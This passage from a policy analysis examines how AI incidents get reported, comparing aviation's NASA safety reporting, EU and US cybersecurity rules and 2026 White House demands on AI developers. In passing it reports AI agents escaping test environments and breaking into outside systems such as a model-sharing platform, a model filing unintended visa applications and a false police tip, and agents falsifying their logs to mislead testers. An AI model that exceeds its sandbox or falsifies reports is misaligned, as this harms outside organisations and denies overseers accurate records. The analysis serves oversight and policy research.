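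The people deciding whether to disclose may see the matter differently. An executive who hopes to sell shares soon after the listing cares mainly about whether the incident becomes public before the sale, and the chance of that may be very small. Research on listed companies suggests that managers are tempted to stay silent and sell. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade on news of a cyberattack they had withheld when disclosure depended more on their own judgement, and were less likely to trade before disclosing when state law clearly required them to report the attack.

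Anthropic has filed to list its shares, and in October 2026 it disclosed its model's visa applications and false police tip without any known pressure from a victim or journalist. The planned listing may have encouraged it to disclose bad news early. But neither case involved a break-in, so both were relatively easy to admit.

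## Confidential reporting channels and government requests

A company that would lose by disclosing an incident publicly may still gain by reporting it to someone who keeps the company's name secret. Suppose a confidential report costs $50,000 to prepare, creates no legal risk, and gets the company $80,000 worth of warnings from other companies. The company would then gain by reporting even an incident that no outsider could discover. Fear of exposure would not lead companies to report such incidents, so a channel that gets them reported is valuable even if it is voluntary.

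### How American aviation collects reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crews. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting reports of close calls. Pilots distrusted a scheme run by the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA had NASA, which does not regulate aviation, collect the reports instead.

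Wei and Heim call the result, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the gold standard for voluntary systems outside a regulator's control. It works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or dispatcher describes what happened, and gives a name and phone number.
2. NASA's analysts read the report. If it reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
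3. The analysts may phone the reporter to ask questions, which they could not do if reports were anonymous from the start.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
5. The analysts take out other identifying details. For example, they replace the exact date and time with a month and a six-hour period.
6. NASA adds a selection of the reports to a public database, and prints examples in a monthly bulletin.

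Reporters want the stamped slip because the FAA will not fine a person who holds one or suspend that person's licence, even if it later proves a violation. The promise has limits:

- The violation must have been inadvertent.
- It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the person is unfit to hold a licence.
- The FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
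- The person must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA can still investigate with evidence from other sources and put the violation on the person's record. A separate rule stops the agency from using the report itself as evidence, again except for crimes and accidents. Neither rule binds an employer or an injured passenger, but by the time they ask for the reporter's name, NASA no longer has it.

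The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, or about 400 every working day. Filing is voluntary, and people often file to protect themselves, so the number of reports cannot show how common any hazard is. But the FAA does learn from the reports about hazards it would otherwise miss. Wei and Heim cite research which found that the system produced information unavailable from any other source.

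### Compulsory and voluntary reports in the EU

The EU combines mandatory and voluntary reporting in aviation. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and people in certain other jobs must report listed types of event within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Staff can also report anything that is not on the list, and anyone else in aviation can report voluntarily.

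The same protections cover both schemes. Governments may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from a report, unless the breach is a crime. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, a protection that the American promise lacks. A person loses these protections by acting wilfully or by seriously disregarding an obvious risk.

The regulation also requires an organisation that finds an actual or potential safety risk to send the authority its first analysis within 30 days and normally its final one within three months. Authorities publish yearly reviews for the public, but only official bodies and people with a safety reason can get information from the central European database.

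The EU's AI Act requires providers to report incidents that cause any of four listed harms, but it has no voluntary reporting scheme of its own. A provider that reports an attack that caused none of these harms does so voluntarily, and the Act offers it no protection.

### Results in other industries

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their evidence suggests that protecting the reporter matters a great deal. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be disclosed in a lawsuit. It also helps if the recipient is not a regulator, because a regulator can punish the reporter and may not want to collect evidence of its own failures.

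But protection alone does not ensure participation. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and also asked NASA to run it, yet only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some left because they thought it did not work. The aviation industry had been involved in designing its system from early on. In rail, each company had to agree to join, so employees of companies that stayed out could not use the system.

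Companies that promise to join a confidential reporting system may be slow to do it, as later happened in rail. After a Norfolk Southern train carrying chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, the largest freight railroads said they would join the rail industry's system. Norfolk Southern was the first of them to join, almost a year later, with a trial for about 1,000 workers.

Several reporting channels usually catch more incidents than a single channel does. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

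The evidence is less encouraging for voluntary reports by companies. By one estimate, manufacturers file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the American database of problems with drugs and medical devices, because the law requires them to. Companies also take advantage of vague rules. When some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. Companies may still volunteer some information, but the two million reports that pilots sent NASA are not a good reason to expect many reports from AI companies.

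### Whether the aviation model suits AI

A pilot who reports to NASA fears one regulator, the FAA, which can encourage reporting by promising not to suspend the pilot's licence. No American agency licenses AI developers, so none can make them the same offer. Developers also fear lawsuits from states and private plaintiffs, losing customers, and revealing secrets to rivals, and no single agency can protect them from all of these.

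Wei and Heim give three more reasons for doubt. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. General-purpose AI causes harm in many industries, so reports would have to come from far more kinds of people than in aviation. The FAA's programmes also depend on its close relationship with airlines, and a similar relationship in AI might let companies influence their regulator too much.

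Hiding the reporter's identity would also be harder in AI than in aviation. More than 800,000 people hold American pilot certificates, so removing the reporter's name and airline usually hides who they are. But only a few companies train frontier models. A report that hundreds of agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into a platform for sharing models would point to OpenAI even if NASA removed every name.

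Ordinary users of AI can more easily report an attack without being identified. Thousands of companies could have an agent that leaked a price list, so an office furniture maker could describe the attack without giving itself away. But it has no licence at risk, so immunity from a regulator would be no use to it. It would need another reason to spend an afternoon on the report, such as a reply explaining how to stop the next attack.

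Two other aviation schemes are closer to what AI developers would need. An airline can usually avoid a fine for a violation if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, and if it fixes the cause. Airlines also pool flight data and safety reports in a programme operated by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, on the understanding that nobody will use the data for enforcement or competitive advantage. This lets rival companies share sensitive information. But inspectors already visit airlines regularly, and the law already requires airlines to report accidents.

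Employees of AI developers could also report incidents under the aviation model. An engineer who had seen OpenAI's agents reach the internet in May 2026 might have reported it to a body like NASA. The engineer would need protection mainly from the employer, and an agency cannot grant that without a law. The report would probably identify the company, and perhaps the few people who had seen the alert.

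### Existing and planned channels for AI

MITRE launched a channel for reporting AI incidents in October 2024. According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, an organisation that submits an incident can see anonymised reports from others. The form has few required fields, which should help a small company that knows little about the model it uses.

Requiring vendors to submit a report before they can read their rivals' reports partly solves the problem of vendors that read reports and write none. If writing a report costs a vendor $50,000 and reading a rival's saves it $200,000, the vendor gains $150,000 by contributing. But once it has access, each further report costs another $50,000 and gains it nothing, so a vendor with five incidents might report only the least embarrassing one. A company that has not yet noticed an attack has nothing to submit, although it may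 need the warnings most.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, serves a much smaller group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. NIST's slides from a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharply distinguish sharing from reporting. Sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions, while reporting is a formal notice that usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. The Forum does information sharing and is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

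The Forum's members share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. An outsider's attempt to steal a model easily fits these categories. An agent's escape from a test fits only if it reveals a flaw or a new capability, and an explanation of why staff ignored an alarm does not obviously fit. The Forum is therefore better suited to warning other developers than to finding out why a developer's safeguards failed.

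The slides also warn against sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. For example, one developer might see signs that another's agents have entered its systems and tell the other developer in confidence. Under the New York and Illinois laws, that warning could give the second developer reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, which would start its 72-hour reporting deadline. Lawyers might then prefer not to receive such warnings. But exempting everything learned through the Forum would let developers use it to delay required reports, so a narrower rule that protects the warning and keeps the reporting duty seems better.

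Broader exchanges are at an earlier stage. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre to share AI security warnings among operators of critical infrastructure. Banks, hospitals and power companies already have similar centres, where analysts collect members' reports and send out warnings without naming the victims. In August 2026 an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

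| Channel | Members | Protection | Figures on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI incident sharing | Organisations that submit an incident; CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Cato Networks collaborated on the wider project | MITRE removes identifying details | None given at the launch |
| Frontier Model Forum | A few of the largest developers | Agreement between members | None given in the May 2026 slides |
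| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Planned by an alliance of more than 120 members | Not settled when announced | None, as it was still a plan |
| Federal AI sharing centre | Intended for critical infrastructure | Not settled when announced | None, as it was still a plan |

Without usage figures, outsiders can't tell whether a confidential channel receives many reports or none. MITRE's public case studies don't show this either, because they come from the media and research papers rather than confidential submissions.

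These channels also depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the sharing of technical warnings. Congress has lately extended that protection only for short periods. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew the law for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). When the law is due to expire in months, members of an exchange can't be sure that a message they share now would still be protected next year. A ten-year renewal would give a new exchange time to win its members' trust.

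### The White House accord and the October demand

The federal government has also tried asking AI companies directly. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk as signatories. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord set no penalties or timeline, and Trump has called it "morally binding".

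Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The task force itself has no statutory authority and no budget.

In October the task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm quickly, according to Hoefer. Its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". By the White House's own account, participants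 did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

At the same meeting, the task force assigned Michael to design a system for AI developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system could cover even a jailbreak that hurt nobody, whereas the state laws generally require a report only after serious harm or evidence of a much greater risk of catastrophe. The number of reports will depend on details such as how serious a jailbreak must be to count. Users jailbreak popular models all the time, and if developers reported every case, Michael's staff would have no time to deal with breaches and hacks.

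The demand came after Anthropic had told the government about its model's visa applications and other unintended actions. Officials had good reason to complain about delay, because Anthropic reported some of the events months after they happened. But other developers saw the White House publicly warn a company that had reported itself. NASA, by contrast, sends people who file reports a stamped slip that protects them.

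### Federal practices and the December dates

The day after the task force met, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate AI agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test environments. The last three concern whom to tell about an incident.

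Several of the practices described earlier would make reporting easier. Companies should score the severity of incidents and near misses by criteria set in advance, and hold drills that include reporting. They should also open a channel for outsiders to report an agent's misbehaviour, which would help an organisation that finds an intruder in its systems and suspects it is a particular company's agent.

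The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision, though it may also suit those that deploy them. NSA (2026) went further in its press release and "strongly" encouraged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. A furniture maker that followed this advice would find little about its own incident, which was an attack rather than a control incident. Michael's system might cover such an attack, but it is for companies that develop AI.

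In early December the White House added deadlines. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The October guidance had only recommended independent auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

| Request | Companies covered | Is it legally binding? | Stated penalty |
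|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Those that signed | No | None |
| Demand for immediate disclosure, October 2026 | AI developers in general | No | A warning, with no specific penalty |
| Michael's reporting system | AI developers | Not by itself; the task force has no power to make law | None announced with the assignment |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Mainly those that train or evaluate advanced agents | No | None |
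| Auditors by 31 December and controls by 31 January | Six companies | No | None in the accord |

Auditors could do more than demands for disclosure to get incidents reported. A company that wants to hide an incident can ignore a request, but it has to worry about an auditor who can read its logs. That worry leads to reports only if the auditor can tell someone outside the company. If the contract allows the auditor to report only to the company's board, the directors will know more, but the chance of exposure will hardly change.

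Choosing the auditors will be difficult too. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research instead of established security firms. Auditors will also probably need AI to search the material they review. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments because there is too much data for people to read, and auditors will face the same data.

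### What happens to a company that ignores the requests

Ignoring any of these requests carries no direct federal penalty. A developer that did not sign the accord and has no legal duty to report an incident breaks no rule by keeping it secret. A signatory that did the same would break a promise, which would be embarrassing but not an offence.

The task force's leaders do have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a developer that advertised its compliance with the accord and then hid incidents. Michael's department buys AI and could switch to other suppliers. These powers give frontier developers strong reasons to cooperate, especially if they want government contracts. But it is hard to predict how the powers would be used, because no published rule defines which incidents matter, when a report is too late or what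 a company will lose.

Ferguson's position creates the problem that the FAA solved by having NASA collect reports. As Stan points out, by early October Ferguson had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped from test environments. A developer that reports another escape to the task force is therefore telling a body that includes its investigator. The task force reportedly recommended limits on liability in November, but these do not separate the people who collect reports from the people who investigate.

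NIST would be a more natural recipient because it writes standards and does not punish companies. Hoefer notes that the October guidance creates channels to NIST, NSA and CISA. Reports to CISA may also qualify for legal protection under the 2022 critical-infrastructure reporting law, so a careful lawyer would rather send a report to CISA than to the task force, unless Michael's system offers similar protection.

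A company should not have to decide which agency to notify during an emergency. Wei and Heim describe a simple solution, the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of many kinds of accident and passes each one to the right agency. For example, it sends reports of oil spills to the environmental regulator and reports of train accidents to the railroad regulator. A similar center for AI could send warnings about flaws to CISA and reports of escaped agents to NIST, and give the FTC only what the law entitles it to.

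### Who learns from the reports

Most of this information would stay inside government and industry. MITRE shares its reports with contributors, the Frontier Model Forum shares information with its members, and Michael's system is meant to warn officials. Only the last of the ten federal practices is to inform the public, and companies do not have to follow it.

Confidential warnings can still protect people who never see them. If OpenAI tells Google how its agents escaped, and Google fixes the same vulnerability, the companies that Google's agents would have broken into are safer. But those companies will not know what to look for in their own logs, and researchers cannot check whether OpenAI's explanation was right. GovAI points out that even the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates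 accidents but cannot punish anyone, publishes its findings.

A confidential channel can also inform the public, as NASA does by publishing the reports it receives without the names. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed account would often identify the company, so whoever receives the reports would have to publish less about each one. Publishing totals would carry less risk of this. Suppose six developers reported 42 escapes in three months, and agents reached an outside organisation's systems in five of them. Readers could not tell how many escapes each developer had, but they could see whether the total was rising from one quarter to the next.

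Even quarterly totals would give the public much more information than it has now. Johnson writes that many researchers at frontier developers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened in the summer of 2026. The totals would show how many of them the companies had found and were willing to report.

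## Whether reporting spreads beyond regulated systems

Laws that cover only some AI systems could still lead organisations to report incidents involving the rest. Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, which is high-risk under the EU AI Act, and an agent that answers sales enquiries, which is not. The company spends €200,000 on staff and procedures for reporting incidents involving the hiring tool. Using the same process to report an incident involving the sales agent costs €3,000 of staff time. The law has made a voluntary report much cheaper, but the company still has the same legal and commercial reasons not to report.

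### How a duty could spread

A reporting duty could spread through a company's own procedures, or because a customer, insurer, certifier or government buyer asks to be told about incidents. Each of these routes already exists in some form, mostly in rules written for cybersecurity.

| Route | Existing example | Who receives the notice | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal process | EU AI Act, Article 17 | Managers, then the authority if the system is high-risk | No |
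| Contracts | EU financial rules (DORA), Article 30 | The bank or other financial customer | No |
| Insurance | Beazley's breach response policy | The insurer | No |
| Technical standards | ISO/IEC 42001 | Users of the AI system | Not necessarily |
| Government purchasing | Pentagon contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 | The Defense Department | No |

**Internal processes.** Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, though the EU has postponed it with the rest of Chapter III. If a company uses one procedure for all its products, staff don't have to work out which law covers a product before they report a problem internally. More incidents should then reach management, which still has to decide whether to tell outsiders. Common forms would make outside reporting less work. The EU has agreed on shared templates for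 cybersecurity incident reports, and the Commission plans to make them compulsory in all member states, according to Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2*.

**Contracts.** DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial companies, prescribes terms for their contracts with technology suppliers. The supplier has to help when an incident affects its service, and for important services the contract must also set out what the supplier has to report. An AI vendor could therefore have to tell a bank promptly about a flaw in its agent, but not a furniture maker that uses the same agent. The duty would spread if the vendor offered every customer the same terms, but a small customer can rarely insist on that. The terms also don't require customers to tell the vendor about an attack, which is how it would learn that its agent leaks price lists.

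**Insurance.** Beazley, a large cyber insurer, has used policy wording that requires customers to report an actual or reasonably suspected breach as soon as practicable if they want help responding to it. An insurer that hears from many customers could warn its other customers, but has no general duty to. A company may not report a small loss because it wants to avoid a higher premium. A policy that excludes AI gives a company no reason to report an AI incident to its insurer. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, though these don't apply to separate cyber policies.

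**Standards.** ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, calls for companies to have a plan for telling users about incidents and a way for outsiders to report harm. It doesn't depend on legal risk categories, so a company can apply it to an ordinary AI sales agent. But the company chooses which parts of its business to certify, and can leave out a measure if it justifies doing so. The standard sets no deadline for telling users.

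**Purchasing.** The Pentagon's clause is the strictest of the five examples. Contractors have 72 hours to report a cyber incident affecting systems that hold certain defence information, and they must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle that information. The clause's definition of an incident includes potentially harmful effects, so contractors can't wait for proof of damage. Under the accompanying rules, a report is not by itself evidence of poor security. A small parts maker that no AI law covers could have to report an attack on its AI agent, but the furniture maker would not if it sold the Pentagon only ordinary desks.

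### Companies that stop at the threshold

In early 2005 ChoicePoint, an American data broker, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their personal details. California was then the only state that required such notices. ChoicePoint notified roughly 110,000 affected people in other states only after press coverage and demands from state attorneys general.

The company had already written the letter and arranged to send it, so the cost of extra notices can hardly explain why it at first notified only Californians. Reporting spread because the Californian letters made the breach public and people elsewhere asked whether they were affected. Frontier developers' reports to California, New York and Illinois are confidential, so they would not prompt the same questions.

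A cautious lawyer would also keep unregulated systems out of the reporting process for regulated ones. The EU AI Act lets a provider conclude that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. If the provider then volunteers a report of a serious failure, the authority may question that conclusion.

Small companies usually have no process to extend. Clusit (2026), an Italian information-security association, describes "two digital Italies": regulated banks and operators of essential services show real signs of improvement, while small manufacturers and subcontractors below the legal thresholds suffer a growing number of incidents. These trends concern incidents rather than reporting, but they suggest that problems are growing where companies are least prepared. Clusit also counts a rise in "undisclosed" incidents as a positive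 sign because it sees selective communication as evidence of good management, which suggests that companies can become better organised without becoming more open.

### Voluntary reports under Europe's cybersecurity rules

The EU's NIS2 directive is the closest test of whether requiring some incident reports encourages voluntary ones. It requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to report significant cyber incidents. Article 30, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also lets them volunteer reports of lesser incidents, threats and near misses. Everyone else can voluntarily report significant incidents, threats and near misses.

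No published EU-wide figures settle whether reporting spreads beyond regulated systems, but figures from some national agencies give partial answers. The Swiss figures below come from the NCSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Austrian ones from CERT.at's *Bericht Internet-Sicherheit Österreich 2024*, and the Belgian ones from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Cyber Threat Landscape and Actions Taken in Belgium* (2026). Switzerland is outside the EU but introduced its own reporting duty for critical infrastructure in April 2025.

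| Country and year | Reports from organisations with a duty | Other reports | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2025 | 222 in nine months | 64,733 voluntary reports | The public sends many of them |
| Austria, 2024 | 23 compulsory reports | 47 voluntary reports | The country still had the older, narrower law |
| Belgium, 2025 | About half of 635 | About half of 635 | Other laws may have required some of these |

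Switzerland received almost 300 voluntary reports for each compulsory one, but the most common subject was attempted fraud, which anyone who gets a suspicious email can report. A narrower channel is more comparable with AI incident reporting. In August 2025 the NCSC began letting organisations on its platform for critical infrastructure send extra information about threats. About 1,600 organisations use the platform, and by the end of November the NCSC had received about 40 such reports.

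Austria's CERT.at had hoped to base its picture of the country's cybersecurity on voluntary reports, but it received too few for sound statistics, even though reports could be anonymous and the threshold for reporting was low.

The few voluntary reports in Austria were still useful because they covered different events from the compulsory ones. Compulsory reports mostly described hardware failures, software problems and human error, because the duty to report applied when a service was disrupted, whatever the cause. Otmar Lendl writes in CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026) that voluntary reports involved malicious activity much more often. The AI laws also base most of their reporting duties on harm, so attacks that fail or do little damage will probably be reported mainly voluntarily.

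Belgium provides the most encouraging evidence. Notifications rose by almost 70% in 2025, and nearly half came from organisations outside NIS2. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Quarterly Cyber Threat Report (QCTR) Event* (2026) treats this as a sign of stronger voluntary reporting. But the agency also credits DORA with increasing the number of reports, so some organisations outside NIS2 may have been required to report under DORA.

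The Belgian totals don't prove that voluntary reporting grew either. A 70% rise to 635 in 2025 implies about 374 notifications in 2024. About half of the 2025 notifications, or 318, came from organisations outside NIS2. If nearly all the 2024 notifications came from such organisations too, their number could have fallen. The agency, which knows who sent the notifications, says that more companies now report voluntarily and calls the change significant. It attributes part of the change to greater trust. Companies also have a practical reason to contact the agency, which took part in 103 emergency responses in 2025, providing forensic help and advice. No comparable public service exists for a company whose AI agent has gone wrong.

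Italy's national agency, ACN, began to see many more incidents after NIS2's reporting duties took full effect in January 2026. According to its *Operational Summary Luglio 2026* (2026), the incidents' impact did not grow, which suggests that the duties revealed incidents that would previously have stayed hidden. But ACN does not separate compulsory from voluntary reports, so the increase may have come entirely from organisations required to report.

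EU-wide totals are even harder to interpret. Countries put NIS2 into national law at different times, so a chart by calendar year blurs its effect. In 2025 malicious actions suddenly overtook system failures as the main cause of reported incidents, but Lendl notes that the published data can't show whether attacks increased or reporting changed. Lendl considers the figures unfit for decision-making and suggests counting from the month the law took effect in each country. If the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did this separately for organisations that NIS2 covers and those it doesn't, the results could show directly whether reporting spreads beyond those required to do it.

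### Before and after breach-notification laws

Australia's data-breach law shows how much a duty can add to voluntary reporting. Before February 2018 most organisations could choose whether to tell the privacy regulator about a breach. In the first year from April 2018, the regulator received 964 notifications, 712% more than in the previous twelve months. That implies about 119 reports in the earlier year:

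964 ÷ 8.12 ≈ 119

If the number of reportable breaches stayed the same, organisations reported about one in eight before the law required it. The share may have been higher, because the law also led them to look harder for breaches and perhaps to report doubtful cases. Even so, the regulator had encouraged voluntary reports for years, and most of the increase came only once reporting was compulsory.

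Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared U.S. states before and after they adopted breach-notification laws, and estimated in 2011 that the laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. Notices therefore seem to have helped people protect themselves, or pushed companies to improve their security. But the study did not measure whether companies also began to report breaches the laws didn't cover.

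Neither case is evidence that requiring companies to report some incidents leads them to report many others. ChoicePoint extended its notices under public pressure, and the other states then passed their own laws instead of relying on companies to follow its example.

### Ordinary companies that run agents

The furniture maker whose agent leaked its price list is among the companies these routes are least likely to reach. It has no high-risk system and so no reporting process to extend. Its industry is normally outside NIS2. It will tell an insurer only if it has a policy that covers the loss, and it is unlikely to seek certification for one sales agent.

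Many companies are in a similar position. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that by early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business operations. About half of the downloads were of tools designed for open-ended environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

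Responding to New York's law for frontier developers, the two researchers argue that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents. They would judge an agent's risk by its autonomy, its tools and where it operates. The furniture maker's agent would look risky by this test because it can read confidential prices and email strangers. The test reflects the danger better than the underlying model's size does, but a duty based on it could fall on thousands of businesses that have nobody to write a report.

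Putting most of the work on the agent's vendor would be more practical. The vendor could add a button that sends its security team a suspicious conversation, the agent's recent actions and the software version, after the customer has removed anything confidential. Matias and Zhang also want infrastructure that makes reporting easier, and *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends exploring automatic data collection. A button would not help with attacks that nobody notices. It would also bring in many complaints about ordinary mistakes, but the vendor can compare reports across customers, which no single customer can do.

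### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run it. If the furniture maker's agent used such a model on the company's own server, the developer would not see the February enquiry or the leaked prices, or even know that the company was using the model. Requiring the developer to report incidents would therefore not get this one reported.

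Misuse is also harder to see when models run on local machines. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. A company that provides a model over the internet might notice thousands of strange requests and close the account, but when a model runs locally, no company handles the requests and there is no account to close.

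New York's governor anticipated part of the problem when she signed the state's law. Her memo, quoted by Longterm Wiki, says that when an unaffiliated party has modified a frontier model, the developer's incident report may describe the developer's limitations. This is fair to the developer, but the state still doesn't get the missing facts.

Matias and Zhang conclude that reporting has to span the whole supply chain. For an open-weight model, that could include the site that distributes the weights, the cloud company that rents out the computers, the vendor of the agent software and the organisation that uses it. The cloud company, for example, might notice unusual network traffic without knowing that an AI model caused it.

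Even a complete report may not lead to a repair. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts self-driving cars with open-source deepfake tools. Uber suspended its self-driving operations after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but developers had copied the deepfake tools thousands of times, so no company could withdraw them. The study's measure of deepfake risk fell markedly after TikTok adopted a policy in August 2020, while later government initiatives had no effect or coincided with a rise. Few incidents were recorded in 2020, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests sending reports to whoever runs a service that many users go through. For open-weight models, that could be a distribution site, which can warn people who download a model but can't recall their copies.

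### Whether outsiders can report instead

If companies stay silent, users, researchers and journalists may fill some of the gap. Officials already typically learn of AI failures from the media, Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). Under New York's law, members of the public as well as developers will be able to use the state's reporting channel, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But the channel is for critical safety incidents, so it is not meant for minor leaks, such as a leaked price list.

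People notice failures that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with California's compulsory reports of self-driving car collisions to see how much the press misses. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, and none in more than half the months, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month. The two counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall in step and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

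The comparison is imperfect because the database also includes incidents outside California and journalists have little reason to cover minor collisions. But car crashes happen in public, often with witnesses and a police report. Outsiders would presumably miss a larger share of attacks on AI agents, which can leave no trace outside a company's logs.

Press coverage can be slow as well. Reports of the self-driving incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, because a deepfake usually has an audience.

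Researchers can test products, publish weaknesses and show what an attack might do, as the Toronto team did, without waiting for a company to disclose anything. Government agencies can scan for some problems. In July 2026 ACN found 1,074 compromised installations of website software by examining what was visible from the internet, and alerted the owners or their service providers. But a scan of the furniture maker's website would not have revealed a false note in its agent's memory.

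Even investigators who get access may not be able to trust what they find. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, have incentives to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise this. METR saw a mild version of this when it found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their logs. Matias and Zhang also call for strong rules on conflicts of interest, which would matter for any investigator who needs a developer's invitation.

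Dixon and Frase conclude that mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public are each insufficient alone. They found that relying on voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. The Future Society proposes a similar mix for AI, with mandatory reporting of the most serious events and voluntary reporting of near misses and operational failures.

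Outsiders are least able to fill in for a company's own reporting when an incident stays inside its systems. OpenAI's agents took over an internal server days before they attacked Hugging Face, and only OpenAI could have warned other developers in time.
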